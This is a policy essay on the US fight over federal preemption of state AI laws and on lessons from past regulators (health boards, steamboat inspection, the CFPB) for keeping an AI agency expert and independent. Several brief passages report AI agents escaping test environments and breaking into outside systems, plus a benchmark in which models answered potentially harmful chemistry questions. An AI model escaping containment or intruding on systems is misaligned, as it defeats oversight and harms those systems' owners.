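In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. No federal AI law existed to take their place. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that the result would be the "worst of both worlds", with states unable to act and no national policy as a backstop, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

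President Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone can't block state lawmaking. This is correct, because a president can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and threats can still discourage states from keeping or passing AI laws.

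Colorado was the first test of how far the federal government can go in overriding state AI laws. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's AI Act, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the suit. The state agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and three days later the court blocked enforcement, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). In May Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker one. No court had yet ruled on the lawsuits themselves, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), so the case didn't settle the extent of federal power.

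A White House letter apparently stopped an AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. His bill passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No federal law imposed any of the bill's requirements.

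In March the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Its framework would have let states enforce general laws on fraud and child protection and decide where companies could build data centers, but states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules (Lennett, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, 2026). The framework would therefore have left much the same gap as the 2025 ban, at least for the most dangerous models.

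### Bills that offer a federal standard

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that, for three years, would have blocked state laws on how AI models are built. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against blocking the state laws.

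Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The federal government would impose its own duties there. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The Commerce Department could also suspend a dangerous model for an initial 45 days.

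| Proposal | State laws it would block | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most AI laws, for ten years | Nothing |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Laws on how models are built, for three years | Safety plans and audits for large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal duties in the same areas, and emergency orders |
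| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Rules in the same areas | Federal duties in the same areas, and suspension by a judge |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Federal duties as a minimum |

A bill that replaces state laws can leave gaps. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write some of the main rules. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal rules are ready. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Dangerous models trained with fewer operations could therefore fall outside the bill, and states might be unable to cover them either, depending on how broadly courts read the bill's ban on new duties.

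Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October, caused the angriest dispute. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) had argued that Congress should override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. The draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Critics said the draft didn't meet the standard Anthropic had set in June.

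Zvi Mowshowitz collected objections to the draft bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin thought that one clause would stop states and their courts from suspending a model even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock also noted that a president could use emergency powers against a company he dislikes, which is a reason for caution about such powers.

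Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He said the draft preserved state liability law, and promised changes to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers it inadequate.

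Cimino cited federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents, but both seem to support the critics. States can't regulate reactor safety, but they still have a strong federal regulator in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses every commercial reactor and can close one. For medical devices, the Supreme Court has linked preemption to how thorough the federal review was. In 1996 it allowed state lawsuits over a device that the FDA had cleared only because it resembled an older one, and in 2008 it blocked most state lawsuits over devices that the FDA had fully approved. Anthropic's draft contains no approval process, so by this reasoning it should displace very little state law.

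After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. By early December, Congress had not passed any law overriding state AI rules.

### One rule or fifty

The best argument for a single rule is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and can't easily build a different one for each state, so the strictest large state may decide what people in the others can use. State laws can also conflict. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can collect to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States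 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small businesses would suffer most, because large ones can more easily afford lawyers in fifty states.

CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but state AI laws cover many subjects, such as deepfakes and workplace surveillance, and few companies will have to follow them all. State laws on frontier safety are fewer and more alike.

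Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has had years to act and hasn't. They also point out that federal bills borrow heavily from the states; the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, closely resembles California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that resemble what companies already do have passed. This weakens the claim that states are regulating without restraint, but it also means that states have tested a fairly narrow range of ideas.

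State experiments are less informative about rare catastrophes than about loans, because the results take much longer to appear. But states can find out whether a reporting rule produces useful reports. California's experience with the Hugging Face break-in has already shown Congress one definition of a reportable incident to avoid, although the FRONTIER Act's definition is very similar.

Fiefia opposes broad preemption but thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. This division seems sensible, for the same reason that Congress took over regulating steamboats. But it doesn't follow that Congress should block state safety laws before it has something better in force. The mortgage rules of 2004 suggest that a weak national standard can be worse than a patchwork of state rules.

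A federal minimum avoids most of that danger, though someone has to decide which state laws are stricter. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is clearly stricter than California's, but a law that required faster reports of fewer incidents would be harder to judge. Under the 2010 consumer finance law, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau can determine whether a state law conflicts with the federal one, and Congress could give an AI agency the same power. Companies would still face several sets of rules, but they could usually comply with all of them by following the strictest, except where two laws contradict each other.

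### Models that cross borders

Congress could regulate every boat on American rivers, including foreign ones, because a boat had to dock somewhere to pick up passengers. In 1882 it extended inspections to foreign steamers carrying passengers from American ports. American law also came to accept certificates from countries with similar inspection rules, so a ship didn't need a full inspection in every country it visited.

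This approach could work for AI models that companies sell as a service, because a government can fine a company with local customers or offices, or block its service. The European Union's AI Act already applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. Governments could also agree to accept each other's evaluations.

Copied weights are much harder to control. Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would also cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained on its outputs, according to the bill text from Rep. Trahan's office. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone abroad with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

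Governments have more control over the advanced chips needed to train frontier models, since chips are physical objects that few companies can make. But developers can use chips located in other countries. Lau and colleagues report that Chinese developers had been renting restricted American chips in data centers outside China, and that the US Commerce Department didn't issue a rule addressing this until 16 November 2026. By then, the department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped as of May.

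Governments eventually need agreements with each other to deal with harms that cross borders. Cholera gave European governments a strong reason to cooperate, and they held their first international conference on it in Paris in 1851. But they disagreed about how the disease spread, and Britain worried that quarantines would damage its trade. They did not conclude an effective treaty until 1892. The next year, at Dresden, governments agreed to notify each other of cholera outbreaks, which required far less trust than a common quarantine policy. Governments could begin with a similar agreement on AI, promising to warn each other promptly when a model breaks into outside systems or someone steals its weights.

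## Keeping a regulator expert, funded and independent

Governments can usefully warn each other about dangerous AI models only if each has an agency that understands the warnings. Such an agency is often easier to create than to keep. Britain and the United States both founded national health boards in the nineteenth century that lost most of their support within a few years, while the steamboat inspectors, whose work was more routine, lasted much longer.

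### Two health boards that lost their backing

Britain's General Board of Health could make a town set up a local health board if more than 23 in every 1,000 residents died each year, even if nobody there had asked for one. Edwin Chadwick, who did much of the Board's work, made many of its enemies. He wanted a public body to take over London's water companies, and he annoyed engineers by insisting on small glazed pipes instead of big brick sewers. Many town councils also disliked taking orders from London.

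In July 1854, a month before the Broad Street cholera outbreak began, the House of Commons rejected a bill to renew the Board's five-year term by 74 votes to 65. Lord Seymour, a former president of the Board, led the opposition. *The Times* preferred "to take our chance of cholera and the rest than be bullied into health".

Chadwick lost his post, and a reorganised Board carried on until 1858 under a member of Parliament who could defend it there. Its medical work then continued at the Privy Council under John Simon, who had compared death rates among customers of the two London water companies.

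The American board had a similar fate. Yellow fever killed about 20,000 people in the Mississippi Valley in 1878, and the next year Congress created a National Board of Health with eleven members, most of them doctors. Congress gave it up to $500,000 and four years of quarantine powers. But the Board had to work through state and local officials, and Louisiana's health board resented federal inspectors near New Orleans.

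The National Board of Health also had a rival in Washington, the Marine-Hospital Service, which treated sick sailors. A tax on sailors' wages paid for the Service's own hospitals and salaried doctors. Its head, John Hamilton, wanted to take over the Board's quarantine work. Yellow fever did not return on the scale of 1878, which made the Board seem less necessary, whether or not its work was the reason. Congress let the Board's powers lapse in 1883 and abolished it ten years later. The Marine-Hospital Service took over quarantine and eventually became the Public Health Service.

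### Why the steamboat inspectors lasted

| Body | Main power | Money | Rivals and allies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Board of Health | Could impose local boards on unhealthy towns | Yearly votes in Parliament | Opposed by water companies, engineers and many towns | Lost renewal in 1854, ended in 1858 |
| National Board of Health | Quarantine, mostly through local officials | Temporary grants | Opposed by Louisiana and the Marine-Hospital Service | Lost its powers in 1883 |
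| Steamboat Inspection Service | Certificates and licences needed to sail | Fixed salaries, with owners' fees going to the Treasury until 1886 | Few rivals, and officers who valued their licences | Merged in 1932, work passed to the Coast Guard in 1942 |

The steamboat service did a narrow job that nobody else did. Ships could not legally carry passengers without its certificates, so Congress would have had to find someone else to issue them if it closed the service. Its legal authority also had no expiry date.

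Frazier suggests that an expiry date on the steamboat law of 1838 might have forced Congress to improve it sooner. But the health boards had expiry dates, and their opponents could close them just by blocking a renewal. It would be safer to put an expiry date on a particular rule, such as a threshold for frontier models, and leave the agency permanent.

The steamboat inspectors grew careless even though their service was long established. On 15 June 1904 the excursion steamer *General Slocum* caught fire in New York, killing about 1,000 people, mostly women and children on a church outing. An inspector had passed the boat's equipment about five weeks earlier, but the fire hose burst and many of the life preservers were rotten. President Theodore Roosevelt dismissed several officials, and the service reinspected New York's passenger boats.

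### Fees from banks that could leave

An agency can also survive by pleasing the companies it regulates. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves its industry instead of the public. It can occur without bribery, as long as officials have a reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), created in 1989, oversaw savings banks and was funded by fees from them. A bank could often choose its regulator by changing its type of charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, moved its bank to the OTS from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The Washington Post later reported that the OTS had promised more flexible oversight of Countrywide's mortgage lending.

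Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before the switch, so the new regulator didn't cause them. Washington Mutual, which paid up to 15 percent of the thrift office's income, is a better example of the damage. A Senate investigation found that examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there from 2004 to 2008 and that the office took no tough action. The bank failed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the thrift office in 2010 and gave most of its work to the OCC.

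Fees also fund the OCC and much of the FDA's drug review, so fees alone don't explain what went wrong. A drug company seeking US approval can't take its application and fees to a more lenient agency. Frontier developers could similarly pay for AI oversight through a charge set by law, provided they couldn't choose who examined them. The audits in Illinois don't meet that condition, because each developer hires its own auditor.

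### What the meatpackers got in 1906

In 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's slaughterhouses, and meat sales fell. The big packers had opposed stricter federal inspection, but they now needed a government stamp to reassure customers at home and abroad. Senator Albert Beveridge's bill would have charged them a fee for each animal inspected and required a date on every can of meat. The packers' allies in the House removed both requirements, and Congress instead funded inspection with a permanent $3 million a year from taxes.

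In return for their support, the packers got a useful inspection stamp at public expense. But the inspection was real, since federal inspectors had to examine animals before and after slaughter and could bar a dirty plant's meat from crossing state lines. Tax funding also made inspectors less dependent on the companies, although Beveridge's supporters worried that Congress would not provide enough of it.

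The inspectors' methods became outdated anyway. For decades they judged carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which can't detect dangerous bacteria. In 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers killed four children, the Agriculture Department overhauled the system and added tests for bacteria.

William Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, suspects a similar bargain in AI. He thinks leading developers favor a government regulator because it would protect them from new competitors. He prefers an industry body like FINRA because he thinks companies know their own business best (Gruver 2026, *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*). But a body run by the leading companies could also protect them from newcomers. In either case, companies can sincerely support regulation and still weaken it, so it is worth checking what each one asked legislators to remove from a bill.

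### Borrowing the industry's experts

Officials can also be captured because they know too little. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. These employees knew the aircraft well, but Boeing paid them, and some later reported pressure from managers. Congress tightened the rules for this arrangement in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes.

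Government testers already draw on outside expertise for AI. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes, developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially harmful.

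That finding is useful, and sharing the work was probably the cheapest way to get it. The danger grows if the government can't write a test without the industry's help or judge whether a company's test is good. An agency needs at least a few people who could have designed the test themselves.

### Toasters and mortgages

In a 2007 article called *Unsafe at Any Rate*, Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, proposed a commission to check consumer financial products for safety. It would be modelled on the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods such as toasters. Warren pointed out that Americans could not buy a toaster with a one in five chance of burning down the house, but could get a mortgage with a one in five chance of losing them their home.

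The comparison clearly showed a gap in the law, but it overlooked that a risky mortgage may suit someone who expects to earn more soon, whereas a toaster that catches fire is bad for everyone. Because a loan's safety depends on the borrower and house prices as well as its terms, a regulator can't test a mortgage once and approve it for the whole country.

Warren's complaint about the existing regulators was stronger. Seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most had other priorities, such as keeping banks profitable. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994, but did not issue broad rules until July 2008, when the crash was well under way. No federal agency regularly examined how independent mortgage companies treated their customers.

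In 2010 Congress moved most of these powers to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It could write rules, sue companies and examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It could also examine mortgage companies, payday lenders and private student lenders of any size.

Congress tried to protect the Bureau from the industry and from yearly budget fights. The Federal Reserve funded it, up to 12 percent of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. A single director would serve five years, and the president could remove the director only for serious failings.

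### How two protections combined badly

In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the limit on firing the director was unconstitutional. The Court let the rest of the law stand, so the Bureau continued, but the president could now dismiss its director at any time. In 2024 payday lenders argued that the Bureau's funding was also unconstitutional, because Congress didn't vote on it each year. The Court rejected this argument seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it was enough for Congress to have identified the source of the money and its purpose.

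After both rulings, the Bureau had funding that Congress didn't need to renew, but the director had to request it. A president who wanted to cut off the Bureau's funding could therefore appoint someone who wouldn't request it. An acting director had already requested nothing for one quarter in 2018, using the Bureau's reserves instead.

Russell Vought, who became acting director in February 2025, went much further. The Bureau received $248.9 million for the first quarter of the 2025 financial year and nothing for the third, according to Mondaq's *Fed Transfers Funds To CFPB For Agency Operations* (2026). It also received nothing for the first quarter of 2026. Vought later requested $75.8 million for the third quarter because of a court order, but told the Fed that the Bureau needed less.

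Congress had meanwhile cut the funding limit to 6.5 percent, or $466.8 million for 2026. Under the old percentage, the limit would have been about $862 million. So the arrangement also didn't stop Congress from cutting the Bureau's money once one party held both Congress and the presidency.

There was also a legal argument for paying the Bureau nothing. The law lets it draw on the Fed's "combined earnings", and the Fed had been losing money. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ruled in December 2025 that the phrase means all the Fed's revenue. Kaplinsky (2026), in *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong*, argues that earnings must mean profits, so the Bureau should ask Congress for money when the Fed makes no profit. By September 2026, three judges had ruled against the attempt to stop the funding (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

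### The cuts and the Bureau's position in December 2026

In February 2025 the leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau closed its headquarters and told employees to stop work. They planned to dismiss up to 90 percent of the staff, but the employees' union sued, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the mass layoffs. She found that the administration probably could not use staff cuts to abolish an agency that Congress had ordered to perform particular duties.

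A later plan would have cut the CFPB's staff from about 1,723 to about 556 (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*, 2026). In June 2026, an appeals court refused to let those layoffs begin immediately (Cai, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*, 2026). Judge Jackson's court then paused its review in July so that a new director could consider the plan if the Senate confirmed one (Jarvis, *Judge OKs Pause On Reviewing CFPB Layoff Plan*, 2026). Mark Paoletta replaced Vought as acting director in August (Mondaq, *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB*, 2026). In September, the Senate Banking Committee voted 13–11 to send Brian Johnson's nomination as director to the full Senate.

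The Bureau lost much of its staff without mass layoffs. On 1 December the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported that almost 40 percent of the Bureau's staff had retired or left voluntarily since January 2025. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* also found that the Bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had started one new enforcement case since adopting its new priorities, down from between 8 and 56 a year in the past.

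Supporters of the cuts say the Bureau is now doing its proper job. The Bureau says it will focus on clear harm to identifiable people, avoid stretching the law, and leave cases to states or other agencies better placed to handle them. For example, it recovered more than $250,000 for over 2,000 customers of the payments company Bilt without a lawsuit. National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026) notes that this approach can get people their money sooner, but also gives other companies less public information about what went wrong.

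Vought wanted Congress to go further, and told a House panel that the Bureau should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. *Republicans ask CFPB's Vought how to curb agency's power* (Berry, 2026) reported in July that other Republicans also wanted a permanent law. They have long complained that one official could write rules for a huge industry without having to ask Congress for money. They also say the Bureau made policy by suing companies over practices that no rule had clearly banned, and that borrowers paid for the extra compliance work.

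The evidence on that last point is mixed. Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery compared banks above and below the $10 billion limit for supervision by the Bureau. They found little effect on total mortgage lending, but some reduction in government-insured loans, which mostly go to riskier borrowers. That reduction hurts some borrowers, though much less than a general loss of credit would.

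Defenders point out that by early 2025 the Bureau had secured about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers, by its own count. Consumer Reports' *CFPB on “life support” one year after it was targeted for shutdown* (2026) estimates that the cases and orders dropped in the following year could have returned more than $3 billion. The estimate is probably too high, since the Bureau might have lost some of the cases, but it is far larger than the refunds from Bilt.

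State officials and private lawyers have taken up some of the work the CFPB abandoned, according to Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026). But they can't easily replace an agency with a legal right to examine a company before anyone complains. The CFPB also withdrew from joint investigations with the states, GAO found, so the states lost its help just as they had more to do.

The critics were right that the original Bureau answered to too few people. The remedy since 2020 has been to make it answer to the president, so companies now face rules that can change completely after an election. A commission with members from both parties might once have been steadier, but in 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such commissioners from being fired. The 2026 ruling kept the Federal Reserve's independence (Ballard Spahr,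 *Mortgage Banking Update*, 2026).

Anyone designing an American AI agency should therefore assume that a president can replace its leaders. The Bureau's statutory duties have protected it better than the limit on firing its director, because employees could ask a court to enforce those duties. Congress could similarly require an AI agency to test certain models, publish the results and answer incident reports within a fixed time. A judge could then stop a president from dismissing everyone who does this work, but couldn't make officials do it well.

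### Three public bodies that examine AI

The US government's main civilian AI testing centre has much less protection than the Bureau. The Commerce Department created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* reports that one director lost the job within days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its safety research.

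| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with no permanent head | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | More than 125 in its AI Office in 2025, many on other work |
| Yearly budget | $10 million | About £66 million, before new money | Part of the Commission's general budget |
| Power over developers | None of its own | None of its own | Can demand information, restrict models and impose fines |
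| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Can compel access |

In October the Trump administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money, but it could also make officials less willing to publish findings that embarrass the president or a favored company.

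The centre also has a powerful rival in the NSA. Under the June executive order, the NSA's director both sets the classified threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside would catch a mistake. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

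Like the National Board of Health, CAISI has few powers and a better-established competitor. The government would probably keep testing models if CAISI disappeared, just as quarantine continued after 1883. But the Board's competitor, the Marine-Hospital Service, published reports on disease, while CAISI's competitor, the NSA, keeps most of its work secret.

Britain has spent much more on its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with £240 million from the government in 2025. In October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' spending at the existing rate.

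The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The trade association techUK had asked for the institute to get more money, which was easy to support because the institute can't fine techUK's members. If Parliament gave the institute powers like those of Chadwick's Board, it might lose some of this industry support and some of its early access to models.

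The European Commission has stronger legal powers than the regulators in California and New York. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and restrict their sale in Europe. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, far more than the penalties in either state.

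Those powers have hardly been tested yet. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, over the agents that had escaped test environments. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If a court agreed, the Commission could punish failures in products on the market but might be unable to act on the break-ins.

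The Commission also depends on outsiders for technical work. In 2025 it offered contractors about €9 million to help it assess AI risks. It can call on a panel of independent scientists, who can formally warn it about a dangerous model. But politicians run the Commission, and they also negotiate trade with the United States, so a large fine on an American developer would never be a purely technical decision.

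### Hiring when a few firms have the experts

Governments have solved shortages of expertise before. The steamboat law of 1838 barred people with a financial interest in making boats or engines from serving as inspectors, which ruled out many of those who understood the machinery. From 1852, fixed salaries attracted better inspectors. Thousands of engineers and pilots worked on the rivers, so the government could have found someone who knew boilers even if every steamboat company had been hostile to it.

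Higher pay will help less with frontier AI. If a good engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, CAISSI could hire ten and have no money left for computers. Congress would also have to lift the limits on government pay, as it has partly done for bank regulators. Even then, most people with recent experience of training a frontier model have worked for one of a few companies, and many own shares in it. A rule against financial interests would exclude those shareholders until they sold their shares, and a ban on returning to the industry might put candidates off altogether.

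The Federation of American Scientists suggests using research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Treasury used the Franklin Institute in much the same way in 1830. The centres should do well on cybersecurity, where they have long experience, but less well at judging how a new training method might change a model's behavior. The Franklin Institute could build its own boilers with a small grant, but only the largest companies can afford to train many frontier models.

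The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each plant but limits how long they may stay at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the staff. An AI agency could similarly rotate examiners among developers. But there are only a handful of developers, so an examiner would soon have worked with all of them, and might hope to be hired by the next one they examine.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a single expert agency for AI and the rest of the technology industry, with power over competition and personal data as well as safety tests. They compare existing law to badly patched software, in which each quick fix makes the next one harder. Pooling scarce experts makes sense, and it worked at first in consumer finance. But an agency that regulates online advertising and app stores as well as frontier models would have many more enemies, and Chadwick's Board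 had too many enemies even with a smaller job. Congress could start with frontier safety and add other duties once the agency had some allies.

Much of the work also doesn't require engineers with million-dollar salaries. Examiners trained like bank supervisors could compare a company's records with its promises, while the agency's few specialists design tests and judge the companies' explanations. Britain's institute has attracted some such specialists with interesting work and early access to models.

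That access is a weakness if companies can withdraw it. Britain is spending £165 million on a new programme to use AI against biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million in model access and usage credits, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). The gift should help scientists tracking diseases, but a testing agency shouldn't depend on gifts from the companies it tests. Parliament could require frontier developers to give the institute free access for testing, so that no developer could withdraw access after a bad report.
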